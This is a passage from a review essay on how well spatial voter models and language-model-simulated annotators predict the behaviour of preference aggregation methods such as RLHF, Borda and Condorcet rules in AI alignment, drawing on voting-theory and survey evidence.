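# How well synthetic voters and simulated annotators predict the behaviour of preference aggregation methods in AI alignment

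## Synthetic testbeds and what it means for one to be valid

Preference aggregation combines many people's judgements into one collective choice. In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, these judgements are mostly about a language model's answers. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and developers train the model towards the preferred kind. Annotators disagree about politics and religion, and also about length, tone and how cautious an assistant should be. The training procedure has to settle these disagreements, and an aggregation method is any rule or procedure that does so, whether it produces a winning answer, a ranking, a scoring function or a finished model.

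Comparing aggregation methods on real people is slow and expensive, because each method can yield a different model and people would have to judge them all. Researchers therefore make many of these comparisons on testbeds. A testbed consists of a set of options, a population with preferences over them, and a score for the methods; in a synthetic testbed, the researcher invents the population. For example, *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) compares the standard training objective with two new ones on five, seven or nine abstract alternatives. It generates the preferences from specified structures, some with a clear order, some nearly tied and some cyclic. When groups with different tastes were mixed, the standard objective often missed the option that a majority preferred to each of the others. The experiment uses no human judgements, and the paper leaves real annotation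 pipelines to future work. How far such a result applies to real annotators depends on how well the invented population reproduces the features of their preferences that affect the comparison.

### Feedback training as a voting rule

The standard way to train on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers pool the comparisons from all annotators and fit a reward model, a function r that gives every response a score. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. The fit usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response y to response z depends only on the difference between their scores:

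P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

Options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%. The formula does not include the annotator's identity, so if 60% of people prefer y to z, the model represents the split as noise around a common scale, even where two groups hold firm and opposite views.

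Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators' preferences differ, one response gets a higher fitted reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. Dividing an option's total by the number of ballots and the number of rivals gives the probability that a random person prefers it to a random rival.

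*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that sorting responses by reward and by Borda score produces the same order. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for a response equals its average win rate in the data, which is its Borda score. The predicted average is the same increasing function of reward for every response, so a response with a higher reward also has a higher Borda score. The underlying identity goes back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that the comparisons came from a Bradley-Terry model, but the two orders match even without that assumption.

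The claim that RLHF is Borda is best read as a statement about an idealised fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a reward function that can give each response any score. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that each annotator sees a tiny part of an endless space of responses, and that the reward model must also score responses nobody has judged. Uneven sampling does limited damage, because the fitted model still follows a Borda count, though one that gives the most weight to the rivals that appear most often. Restricting the reward function is worse. Halpern and colleagues recount a theorem by Luise Ge and co-authors showing that if the reward must be a linear function of fixed features, the fitted model can score response z above response y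 even though every annotator prefers y.

The main alternatives come from the same theory of voting:

- Majority-based rules use only the winner of each head-to-head vote or the number of people on each side. Copeland's rule ranks options by how many such votes they win, and Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise judgements. Both choose the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head to head, whenever there is one.
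- A maximal lottery, which Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose for alignment, is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats by expected majority margin. It puts everything on the Condorcet winner if one exists and spreads its weight when majorities run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A).
- Maximising the worst-off group's reward means choosing the option whose least satisfied group is as satisfied as possible. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, trace the choice between average reward and protection of minorities to an old divide in welfare theory.

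Developers can also change the aggregation rule without meaning to. Some replace the annotators' split on each pair with a single majority label before fitting the reward model, and Halpern and colleagues note that this turns Borda into Copeland.

### Three kinds of invented population

The oldest kind consists of spatial voters. Each person has an ideal point in a space, each option has a position in the same space, and people like an option less the further it lies from them. In the simplest version,

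utility of option x to person i = −(distance between i and x).

The simulations in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) include spatial voters of this type. They also include the simplest alternative, impartial culture, in which all rankings are equally likely. Alignment research has since adopted spatial voters. *PAL* (2024) tests a method for learning from diverse annotators on 100 simulated users in three groups. The users are placed in a 16-dimensional space, and each judges 100 pairs of items. The items are random points from a normal distribution, with no prompts or text. Theorists also use spatial models. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, contrast their analysis with work that places voters and candidates in a common space, and consider it more expressive not to assume one.

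Language models given personas are a newer kind of population. A persona is a written profile of a real or invented person, and the researcher instructs a model to judge as that person would. The profile may be a line about occupation and age or the full demographic record of a real survey respondent. AlpacaFarm and PERSONA are two testbeds that take their judgements from prompted models. Unlike points in a space, personas can react to real text, but it is less clear how much they differ from one another. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) had a reward model score eight responses per prompt for each of 500 personas. On close to 90% of prompts, a majority of the personas favoured the same response.

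Zollo and colleagues wanted more disagreement than that, and built users as weighted mixtures of reward models. They took ten existing reward models and gave each simulated user i a set of ten weights:

reward of response y to user i = w₁ × RM₁(y) + w₂ × RM₂(y) + … + w₁₀ × RM₁₀(y)

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random shares that add up to one, and a single parameter α controls how even the shares are. With these users, a majority agreed on the best response for only about half of the prompts. That diversity depends partly on α. As α grows, all users converge on the same average taste, and as it shrinks, each user becomes a near-copy of one of the ten models. Zollo and colleagues already saw tight clusters at α = 0.01. *PAFO* (2026) simulates 100 users at α = 0.001, which in practice means that they share about ten tastes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational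 Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) draws 2,000 users at three values of α from 0.001 to 0.1, and also reports results on human data.

### Five annotators on a line

A small example shows how much can depend on the way a spatial testbed is built. Responses A, B and C lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line. Three annotators are at 0 and two are at 1.6, and each ranks closer responses higher. The three at 0 rank A first, then B, then C. The two at 1.6 are 0.6 from B, 1.4 from C and 1.6 from A, so they rank B first, then C, then A.

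A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. It also has the highest summed utility. The Borda count ranks B first, with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these ballots gives B a 58% chance of winning against A, although three of the five annotators prefer A. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same ballots, with colours in place of responses, as evidence against standard RLHF.

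If C moves from 3 to 3.3, it is 1.7 away from the two annotators at 1.6, slightly further than A, so they rank B first, then A, then C. Borda now gives A 8 points, B 7 and C 0. This agrees with the majority, so the complaint against Borda no longer applies. Every annotator's preference between A and B is the same as before, and C loses in both versions.

Borda picks A when C is between 1 and 2.2, B when C is between 2.2 and 3.2, and A again when C is beyond 3.2. A researcher who draws C's position uniformly between 1 and 4 will report that Borda misses the majority's choice a third of the time, while one who draws it uniformly between 1 and 11 will report a tenth. Both reports would be correct for their testbeds. The sampling of comparisons has a similar effect. With C at 3, the fitted reward model would put A first if C appeared in comparisons less than half as often as each of the other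 two.

B may still be the right answer. Maximising the worst-off group's reward picks B at every one of these positions, because nobody is more than 1 away from it. But the example shows that a finding such as "Borda fails in a third of cases" depends as much on where the losing options are placed as on Borda itself. In RLHF, the losing options are the other responses the language model generated, so a testbed has to model those responses accurately as well as the people.

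### Three tests of validity

People who call a synthetic population "valid" can mean quite different things by it.

*Individual agreement* means that each simulated person makes the choices that the corresponding real person makes.

*Outcome agreement* means that an aggregation method produces the same result from the simulated population as from the real one, whether that result is a winner, a ranking, or shares of support.

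*Method agreement* means that the testbed ranks the aggregation methods in the same order as a test with real people would, with about the same differences in performance between them.

If a simulation matched each person's choice on every pair of options, any rule that works from rankings would give the same outcome for the simulated people as for the real ones. No simulation matches people perfectly, and an imperfect match guarantees very little about the outcome. Suppose that the five annotators above, with C at 3, are the real people. Together they make 15 pairwise choices. The table shows four faulty simulations of them and whether each method finds the Condorcet winner. With the real people, Copeland finds it and Borda does not.

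| Fault in the simulation | Choices right, of 15 | Majority winner (really A) | Borda winner (really B) | Copeland against Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator at 0 puts B above A | 14 | B, wrong | B, right | Tied, wrong |
| C lies at 3.3 instead of 3 | 13 | A, right | A, wrong | Tied, wrong |
| Both annotators at 1.6 trade ballots with two of those at 0 | 7 | A, right | B, right | Copeland better, right |
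| Every annotator has A and B the wrong way round | 6 | B, wrong | A, wrong | Copeland better, right |

The simulation with 14 of 15 choices correct gets both the majority winner and the comparison of the two rules wrong. Swapping ballots between voters leaves fewer than half of the choices correct but changes no collective result, because these rules ignore who cast which ballot. Reversing A and B makes the individual choices and both winners wrong, but still leads to the right conclusion about how the two rules compare.

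With real data, too, synthetic respondents can pass one test and fail another. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, gave five language models the demographic profiles of actual respondents from six published political science studies and showed them the same choices. The studies were conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two profiles (of immigrants, candidates or climate treaties, say) that vary in many attributes at once. In all 13 set-ups and for all five models, the shares of each attribute among the chosen profiles came close to the human shares. But no model reached the researchers' threshold for matching individual choices in any set-up where they could check this. The models often got the direction of an attribute's effect right but its size wrong. Their average error in size was frequently more than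 0.05, which is about the size of a typical human effect in such experiments.

That first success is less impressive than it looks because the experimental design fixes how often each attribute appears, so an agent choosing at random would probably have come close on the shares too. The failures came from cheap and now dated models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which Hung and colleagues chose deliberately, and they do not present the results as the best that models can achieve. Their conclusion that validity is "claim-dependent and hierarchical" is more reliable than any single number in the study. The study does not compare aggregation methods, so it bears on method agreement only indirectly.

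Individual preferences can also differ from collective ones among real people. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for each user and compared these rankings with the pooled ranking. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores but 0.43 with Elo ratings, a related scoring system, so some of the lower figure may reflect estimation noise. Either way, a simulation could reproduce the pooled ranking and still predict a particular user's preferences poorly.

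Research outside alignment has also examined whether synthetic data rank methods in the same order as real data. In *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions*, Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2018) consider a hospital that cannot release its records but wants outsiders to find the best algorithm for them. The hospital could release synthetic records instead, provided that algorithms compare on those as they would on the real ones. They define Synthetic Ranking Agreement as the proportion of pairs of methods that come out in the same order on both datasets. In a trial with twelve prediction algorithms and data on heart failure, they flipped a growing share of the labels at random. This should make every algorithm perform worse but need not change their order, and at one point agreement rose as the noise increased. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023)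 shows theoretically that synthetic data can rank two models correctly without having the same distribution as the real data. This is encouraging for work with synthetic voters, who do not match real ones in every respect.

A realistic testbed can also rank methods wrongly. Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, examined two ways economists simulate data resembling their own dataset to choose a method for estimating a policy's effect. Neither is likely to be informative except under restrictive conditions. In an application where the estimators' actual performance was known, resampling the original data did at least as well as these simulations, and often better.

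Order alone is also too coarse a measure. Jordon and colleagues warn that their score depends on which methods are compared, and that including several variants of one method can distort it. Order also leaves out the size of the differences between methods. *Synthics* (2026), which uses artificial physics-like datasets to choose settings for machine-learning models, reports rank correlation with real data separately from regret, the performance lost by adopting the setting that looked best on synthetic data. Many of the top settings performed almost equally well on real data, so choosing even the tenth best lost little performance. Similarly, a testbed does little harm if it reverses two aggregation methods that are nearly tied among real people. But if it shows a large gap where people would show none, it can lead a developer to adopt a more complicated method for no benefit, and counting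 correctly ordered pairs won't detect that error.

Evidence for one kind of agreement can easily be mistaken for evidence of another. Zollo and colleagues expect progress on their testbed to carry over to real applications, as progress on ImageNet, an artificial image-recognition benchmark, carried over to practical vision systems. This is a claim about method agreement, and they do not claim that their mixture users portray people faithfully. However, the human comparison they report is about outcomes. On opinion-survey questions, the spread of answers among the simulated users scored 0.839 out of 1 for closeness to the US population, higher than any language model in the study that supplied the questions. Survey answers are very different from chatbot responses, and a match in their spread does not show whether a method that does well on mixture users would do well on people. *This human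 study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that partial checks of this sort cannot rule out systematic bias in simulated answers, even under optimistic conditions. Supporting the ImageNet analogy would require running the same methods on both populations and comparing the results.

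## The case that spatial models generate realistic voters

Defenders of spatial models claim that the models can produce realistic ballots. If a researcher draws positions for voters and candidates from suitable distributions, the resulting rankings should have the same statistical pattern as rankings in real elections, and voting rules should then perform on them much as they would in practice. This claim doesn't require that people measure distances before they vote. *Empirical Analyses of a Spatial Model of Voter Preferences* (2016), a Virginia Tech thesis, aimed to let researchers generate votes that are statistically indistinguishable from real ones.

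Researchers simulate voters' rankings because real ones are scarce. In most elections, voters name only one candidate, but measuring how often a rule fails to elect the Condorcet winner requires every voter's full ranking. Plassmann and Tideman (2013), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, judge that there are not nearly enough ranked ballots from real elections to estimate such frequencies directly.

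### What was wrong with impartial culture

For decades, researchers usually generated voters with impartial culture, a model that gives each of the six possible rankings of three candidates the same chance. In an electorate of a million, each candidate's share of first choices almost always falls within a tenth of a percentage point of one third. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, object that real results look nothing like this. The near-ties also distort comparisons between voting rules, which disagree most when a race is close. A common variant, impartial anonymous culture, makes every possible division of the voters among the six rankings equally likely, so lopsided results occur. Theorists chose both models mainly because they are easy to work with. William Gehrlein, who derived many of the results, wrote that none of the studies he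 surveyed had suggested that such models reflect reality.

In 1978, John Chamberlin and Michael Cohen compared voting rules in simulated four-candidate elections, placing voters and candidates in a space of several dimensions. Plurality elected the Condorcet winner less often than the Borda count did. In 1984, Samuel Merrill simulated elections with five candidates, using both a spatial model and one in which each voter's liking for each candidate was random. The Borda count and approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, did well at electing the candidate with the highest total utility, and plurality did badly. Neither study fitted its spatial model to real ballots. Merrill's results are part of the evidence that the frequency of voting failures depends heavily on the generator, but they do not show which generator is more realistic.

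### From positions to rankings

Tideman and Plassmann (2012), in *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections*, compared twelve ballot-generating models with two collections of three-candidate rankings, one from actual elections and the other from surveys. A model fitted well if its ballot counts over many elections were distributed like the observed ones, even if it did not predict any particular election. The spatial model fitted far better than any of the other models from earlier simulation studies, including impartial culture. In a companion paper, they found its output identical, by various measures, to the observed distributions in three data sets.

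The model places three candidates, A, B and C, in a plane. The voters' ideal points form a round cloud that is densest in the middle (a circular normal distribution). For each pair of candidates there is a line on which a voter would be equally far from both. The three lines meet at one point, T, and cut the plane into six wedges. Everyone inside a wedge has the same ranking, and the wedge opposite holds the reverse ranking. The expected share of each ranking is the part of the cloud that lies in its wedge:

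expected share of ranking r = integral of the density of ideal points over wedge r

Four numbers determine all six shares: the distance from T to the centre of the cloud, and three angles that give the directions of the lines. The three candidates have six coordinates in total, but rotating them all around the centre of the cloud doesn't change the shares, and neither does moving them all the same distance towards or away from T.

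If the cloud is centred on T and the wedges are equally wide, every ranking has an expected share of one sixth, as in impartial culture. Moving the centre 0.6 standard deviations (about the average distance in the fitted model) into the middle of the ABC wedge raises ABC's share to 31%. Its neighbours ACB and BAC get 21% each, CAB and BCA get 10% each, and CBA gets 7%. These shares are plausible for a real election, with candidate A getting 52% of first choices and beating B by 62 to 38.

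To generate many elections, Plassmann and Tideman draw the distance from a Weibull distribution and the angles from a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters estimated from real voting data. They then have to turn expected shares into ballots. If voters chose independently, the counts in a large electorate would hardly stray from the expected shares, and Plassmann and Tideman found that real ballots vary more than that. They therefore added extra variation, again set to match the data. For n voters and a ranking with expected share p,

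variance of its ballot count = n × p × (1 − p) × (330 + n) / 331

With a thousand voters, this is about four times the variance that independent voting would give. Even in a very large electorate, a ranking expected to get a sixth of the vote will typically land about two percentage points above or below that share.

The realistic ballots therefore come from a spatial model plus noise that is unrelated to positions. This combined model has six fitted parameters, while impartial culture has none, so some of its advantage must come from that flexibility. The model can still be used to generate ballots, but its good fit is weaker evidence that the spatial structure is correct.

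A more serious limit is that the calibration covers only three candidates. With four, the wedges are three-dimensional, and Plassmann and Tideman had no algorithm for computing the shares. They could easily simulate more candidates but had not found parameters that would make the results match real elections, so they confine their conclusions to three-candidate contests. The alignment testbed by An and colleagues has five to nine alternatives, well outside the range where anyone has shown this model to fit.

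### Fourteen rules on calibrated voters

Plassmann and Tideman used the calibrated model to simulate a million elections at each of several electorate sizes, from 10 voters to about a million. They counted how often 14 voting rules produced ties or any of nine paradoxes, such as electing a candidate who loses every head-to-head vote. Two little-used rules, Black's and Nanson's, did best overall. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the Borda winner. Nanson's rule repeatedly removes candidates whose Borda score is no better than average.

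The table compares their figures with those from the older generators, showing how often each rule passed over a Condorcet winner. The Coombs rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places until someone has a majority, and anti-plurality elects the candidate with the fewest last places.

| Rule | Impartial culture, 25 voters | Calibrated spatial model, 21 voters | Impartial anonymous culture, many voters | Calibrated spatial model, 1,000,000 voters |
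|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coombs | 3.7% | 0.8% | not compared | not compared |
| Borda | 9.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Plurality | 20.9% | 9.2% | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| Anti-plurality | not compared | not compared | 37.0% | 13.7% |

The first column comes from Merrill and the third from Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley. The rules rank in the same order under every generator, but the size of the differences changes. Plurality finds the Condorcet winner less often than Borda does, by almost 12 percentage points under impartial culture and by less than 4 on calibrated voters. The crude impartial culture model would therefore have been enough to tell which of these rules finds the Condorcet winner more often, but it would have badly misled anyone weighing that advantage against the drawbacks of switching rules.

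Calibrating to a single election does not solve this problem. A model that Stern fitted in 1993 to one American Psychological Association presidential election again gave the same order, but plurality failed to elect the Condorcet winner 13.4% of the time with 201 voters. In the calibrated spatial model, the figure is 6.4% with 101 voters.

Tideman and Plassmann (2014), in *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the “best” candidate?*, used spatial voters to estimate how often each of 14 rules elects the best candidate. Black's rule tended to do best on this measure too, especially with few voters. Plurality, anti-plurality and the Bucklin rule, which adds lower choices to the count until someone has a majority, tended to do worse than the other eleven, especially with many voters.

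A simulation can answer this question because it contains the voters' positions as well as their ballots. In a round cloud, the candidate nearest the centre has the highest average utility. But the calibration data are rankings, which don't show how much better the best candidate is. Moving all three candidates away from T widens the gaps in utility without changing any ballot. The calibration therefore supports estimates of how often a rule picks the wrong winner much better than it supports estimates of how much utility is lost when it does.

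The choice of voting rule often makes no difference to the outcome. *Choosing among the Variety of proposed Voting Reforms* (Tideman, 2023) cites work by Chang-Geun Song in which some pairs of rules produce different outcomes as little as 2.54% of the time. Small errors in a generator could easily hide differences of that size.

### A check against ratings of real politicians

Green-Armytage and colleagues tested generators by their implications for voting rules, which is closer to the purpose of a testbed. They used two long-running survey series in which people rate politicians on a "feeling thermometer". They treated the ratings as utilities and made an election from every set of three politicians in each survey. The German Politbarometer yielded 126,637 elections from 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008. The American National Election Studies yielded 847 from ten presidential election years.

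They also generated elections with 99 voters each from impartial culture, impartial anonymous culture and two spatial models, with one and eight dimensions. In the spatial models, voters and candidates came from the same normal distribution, and a voter's utility for a candidate was minus the distance between them. They then scored 54 voting rules on every source by how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total utility, assuming that everyone voted sincerely. The table gives the correlation between the rules' scores on simulated voters and their scores on survey respondents.

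| Generator | Correlation with German survey | Correlation with American survey |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, eight dimensions | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 0.862 | 0.921 |
| Impartial culture | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| Spatial, one dimension | 0.589 | 0.785 |

The eight-dimensional model agrees with each survey more closely than the two surveys agree with each other, which they do at a correlation of 0.946. The model had not been fitted to either survey, and Green-Armytage and colleagues chose eight dimensions only as an example of a higher-dimensional space. This is the strongest support so far that spatial voters rank methods as people would, and it doesn't depend on the noise layer in the calibrated model.

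In the bottom row, a spatial model with one dimension did worse than impartial culture. On a line, a candidate who stands between two others is nobody's last choice, like response B in the earlier example of five annotators. Rankings of human candidates rarely look like that. This unrealistic pattern also changes which rule scores best. On five of the six sources, a positional rule, which awards points by rank as the Borda count does, had the highest score among rules that use only rankings (on the American data it tied for first). In the one-dimensional model, every positional rule did worse than every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner.

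Impartial culture's respectable correlations with the two surveys also depend on which score is used. They fell to 0.566 and 0.623 when Green-Armytage and colleagues measured how often no group could gain by misreporting its preferences if everyone else voted sincerely.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.987 figure. Of the 54 rules, 44 belong to four families in which the researchers varied one parameter in small steps, and Jordon and colleagues warned that variants of one method can distort this kind of agreement. Many of the scores are also almost the same. On the German data, plurality elected the candidate with the highest total 90.3% of the time and Borda 95.4%, while the rules that always elect the Condorcet winner did so between 95.1% and 95.4% of the time. A generator that matches this pattern gives good reason to avoid plurality but little help in choosing among the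 better rules.

Thermometer ratings aren't ballots, either. A respondent who gives a politician 70 out of 100 isn't committing to anything, and may mean something different by 70 than the next person does. Each of these elections also excludes anyone who did not rate all three politicians, so it lacks the incomplete ballots found in real ranked elections. Green-Armytage and colleagues accept that the ratings may not be comparable between people, but argue that they at least come from real people judging real politicians with no obvious reason to misreport, and that every alternative rests on assumptions further from anything observed. That is a fair defence of using the surveys as a benchmark. Tideman and Plassmann's earlier test addresses the objection about ballots more directly because it uses rankings from actual elections, though only for the shares of the six possible rankings.

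### Whether voters choose by distance

If voters choose the nearest candidate, that would largely explain why spatial simulations succeed. *U.S. Presidential Elections 1968-80* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1984) used thermometer ratings to place voters and candidates on common maps, and found support for sincere spatial voting in two-candidate races. *Who are the spatial voting violators?* (Boatright, 2008) used a simpler test, based on where American survey respondents placed themselves and both major-party candidates on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

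In the nine presidential elections from 1972 to 2004, between 9% and 15% of these voters chose the candidate they had placed further away, with an average of 12.1%. Of these exceptions, 60.5% involved a difference of only one point on the scale. Boatright counted voters who were equally far from both candidates as consistent with the theory.

The 88% success rate probably overstates the theory's accuracy. People may place a candidate near themselves because they already like that candidate, and the survey asked for the placements one after another, which encourages consistent answers. Only 58.5% of respondents could place themselves and both candidates. The exceptions also followed a pattern. In seven of the nine elections they leaned towards the eventual winner, and voters who were equally far from both candidates tended to do the same. Many voters seem to have been drawn to the winner regardless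 of their own position.

Jessee (2010), in *Partisan Bias, Political Information and Spatial Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, put voters and candidates on one scale without relying on respondents' own placements of the candidates. To do this, he asked citizens whether they agreed with specific policy proposals on which Barack Obama and John McCain had taken public positions. His earlier study of the 2004 election found that independents chose largely as spatial theory predicts, while party supporters' choices departed strongly from its predictions. Boatright reports that party influenced less politically sophisticated voters most strongly.

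Some of what looks like distance voting may be party voting. *Does the Ideological Proximity Between Candidates and Voters Affect Voting…?* (Tausanovitch and Warshaw, 2017) found that the positions of individual candidates had only a modest effect on votes in US House elections. It concluded that people mostly vote for the party closer to them, whatever the candidate's views.

Other rivals keep the space but change how voters use it. Some models add valence, meaning qualities such as competence that all voters value. Mauerer describes work that estimates valence as a constant for each party, added to every voter's utility. Directional theory, which George Rabinowitz and Stuart Macdonald proposed in 1989, holds that voters want a candidate who is firmly on their side of an issue, so a mild supporter of a policy may prefer a strong advocate to a mild one. The measure of distance is also open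 to dispute. Rivero found that voters in Galicia, the Basque Country and Catalonia add up their distances from a party on the left-right and nationalist dimensions (a Manhattan metric) instead of measuring in a straight line. By that measure, a party two units away on both dimensions is further off than one three units away on a single dimension, although it is slightly nearer in a straight line.

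These theories are hard to tell apart in surveys because they usually predict the same vote. Tomz and Van Houweling therefore ran a survey experiment on health care policy, using pairs of candidate positions for which the theories predict different votes. For example, if a voter wants spending to rise by 4% and the candidates propose 3% and 8%, a proximity voter chooses 3% and a directional voter chooses 8%. A third type, the discounting voter, expects any winner to deliver only about half of what was promised, and so also chooses 8%. If the proposals are 8% and 12%, the discounting voter still chooses 8% but the directional voter chooses 12%. Tomz and Van Houweling found proximity voting about twice as common as discounting and four times as common as directional voting.

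For simulated ballots, with three candidates, some of these disputes turn out not to matter. Take a voter at i and a candidate at x, both measured from the neutral point, and write the two rivals as

valence: utility = v(x) − (distance between i and x)²

directional: utility = i · x

where v(x) is the candidate's general appeal and i · x is the scalar product, which grows as the candidate moves further in the voter's direction. In both models, the voters who are indifferent between two candidates still lie on a straight line at right angles to the line joining those candidates. The three lines still meet at one point and still cut the plane into six wedges, although the meeting point has moved. A pure distance model with the candidates in different places would give every voter exactly the same ranking. No collection of three-candidate rankings, however large, can tell these theories apart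 in their simple forms.

Critics of spatial theory and defenders of spatial testbeds can therefore both be right. Plassmann and Tideman say that they use the model because it comes closest to the observed ballots, "not because we want to defend it as a model of voter behavior". They cite a study by Marc Henry and Ismael Mourifié that tested and rejected the claim that voters behave as the model describes. With more candidates, however, the equivalence no longer holds in general, so it matters whether voters really choose by distance, and the calibration does not cover those cases.

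### Ballots that come in blocs

Party loyalty is harder to fit into the wedges because it favours different candidates for different voters. It divides an electorate into blocs, whereas the calibrated model has a single round cloud. *Can Statistical Models Capture Mamdani's Success?* (Pearce, Lipman and colleagues, 2026) shows how pronounced such blocs can be. It analyses 1,071,081 ballots from New York City's 2025 Democratic mayoral primary, in which voters could rank up to five of eleven candidates. Zohran Mamdani and Brad Lander, both progressives, had endorsed each other, and their main opponent was the centrist Andrew Cuomo. Nearly 47% of ballots ranked both Mamdani and Lander, while only 10.5% ranked both Mamdani and Cuomo.

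One of the fitted models belongs to a family that theorists use to justify voting rules. Such a model treats each ballot as a noisy copy of one shared ranking, and the rule's result is the shared ranking that makes the observed ballots most likely. The version fitted here corresponds to repeatedly eliminating the candidate with the fewest first choices. Oddly, it implies that among voters who rank the overall winner first, every other candidate is equally likely to come second. Lander received about 266,000 more second places from supporters of Mamdani, the winner, than the model predicted. The model's prediction of Mamdani's first-choice total was also off by about 60,000.

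The two alternatives did better even with a single bloc of voters. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to full rankings, and the Benter model also lets voters be less decisive about their lower choices. Pearce and colleagues tried both models with one to six blocs, each with different tastes. In the Benter model, most of the improvement came with the second bloc. They settled on a Benter model with three blocs. About 40% of voters strongly favoured Cuomo, 33% strongly favoured Mamdani and then Lander, and 27% divided their support more evenly between the two. With just 44 parameters, this model came within 3.8% of Mamdani's first-choice total and matched the pairwise counts almost exactly.

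Pearce and colleagues did not test a spatial model, so their result does not settle whether spatial voters are realistic in general. A researcher can put several clusters of voters into a space, as *PAL* did with its three groups of simulated users. A single cluster may also reproduce the shares of three candidates well enough while missing divisions that appear only among eleven. But the New York ballots are evidence against assuming a single cluster by default, at least where candidates campaign as allies and supporters follow their lead, and against generating voters from a single Bradley-Terry scale, which has no blocs.

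One drawback of models with blocs, according to Pearce and colleagues, is that they offer no obvious way to choose a winner. This hardly matters for a testbed, because the model only has to supply the voters, and the rules being compared determine the winner.

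## The case that simulated annotators can stand in for people

Spatial voters can rank points but not chatbot answers, so testbeds that use real text get their simulated judgements from language models and reward models. The case for these simulated annotators is that a comparison of aggregation methods needs many judgements of the same options and needs to rank the methods correctly. Neither requires any simulated annotator to choose as a particular person would.

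The most obvious argument for simulated annotators is that they cost less. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of answers, plus $242 for each model evaluated afterwards. At the prices they report, their simulated annotators do the same work for about $60 for the comparisons and $10 for each model evaluated.

Simulated annotators also stay available. A new method produces answers that nobody in an existing dataset has judged, and the original annotators are rarely available to judge them. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built the synthetic population in *PERSONA* partly for this reason, although PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences over chatbot answers, already existed. Zollo and colleagues also wanted a testbed that doesn't change between experiments. They used open reward models, which anyone can run again,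 rather than GPT-4 as a judge, partly because GPT-4's behaviour drifts.

Most voting rules require every voter to rank all of the same options. Comparing every pair among 100 statements would take a person 4,950 choices. Real annotators judge only a few pairs each, so researchers have to fill the gaps with a fitted model. Simulated annotators can judge every option, which gives the voting rule complete rankings to work with.

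Simulated annotators will get some judgements wrong, and Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Should We Listen to More?* that simulators predict some people better than others. But these errors matter to a comparison of aggregation methods only if they change how the methods rank. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) gives an example from search engines, where language models replace the people who judge whether a document answers a query. The model's judgements agreed best with human labels when it compared documents in pairs. Simpler ways of prompting the model produced judgements that matched the labels less well but came closer to the established ranking of the search systems.

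Kang (2025), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, defends the substitution on theoretical grounds. He shows that replacing people with personas is equivalent to replacing one group of people with another, such as New Yorkers with Jakartans, if and only if two conditions hold. The method being tested must see only the panel's combined score, and that score must depend only on what the method submitted, not on which method submitted it. If both hold, the remaining question is how many personas it takes to tell two methods apart. This supports the integrity of the benchmark, but personas and people may still rank the methods differently, just as people in New York and Jakarta may. Kang writes that matching human scores is neither necessary nor expected. Finding out whether the rankings match requires running the same methods on both populations.

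### AlpacaFarm: the same methods with simulated and human feedback

In 2023, Dubois and colleagues started with LLaMA 7B, a small open language model, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations of how to follow instructions. This model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 other instructions. Simulated annotators and crowdworkers separately chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained models on each set of choices and measured how often each model's answers to 805 new instructions beat those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. Simulated annotators judged the models trained on simulated choices, and people judged the models trained on human choices.

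The simulated annotators were 13 combinations of model and prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003. The prompts differed in format and worked examples, and one told the model to prefer long answers while another told it to prefer short ones. For training, Dubois and colleagues also flipped 25% of the choices at random.

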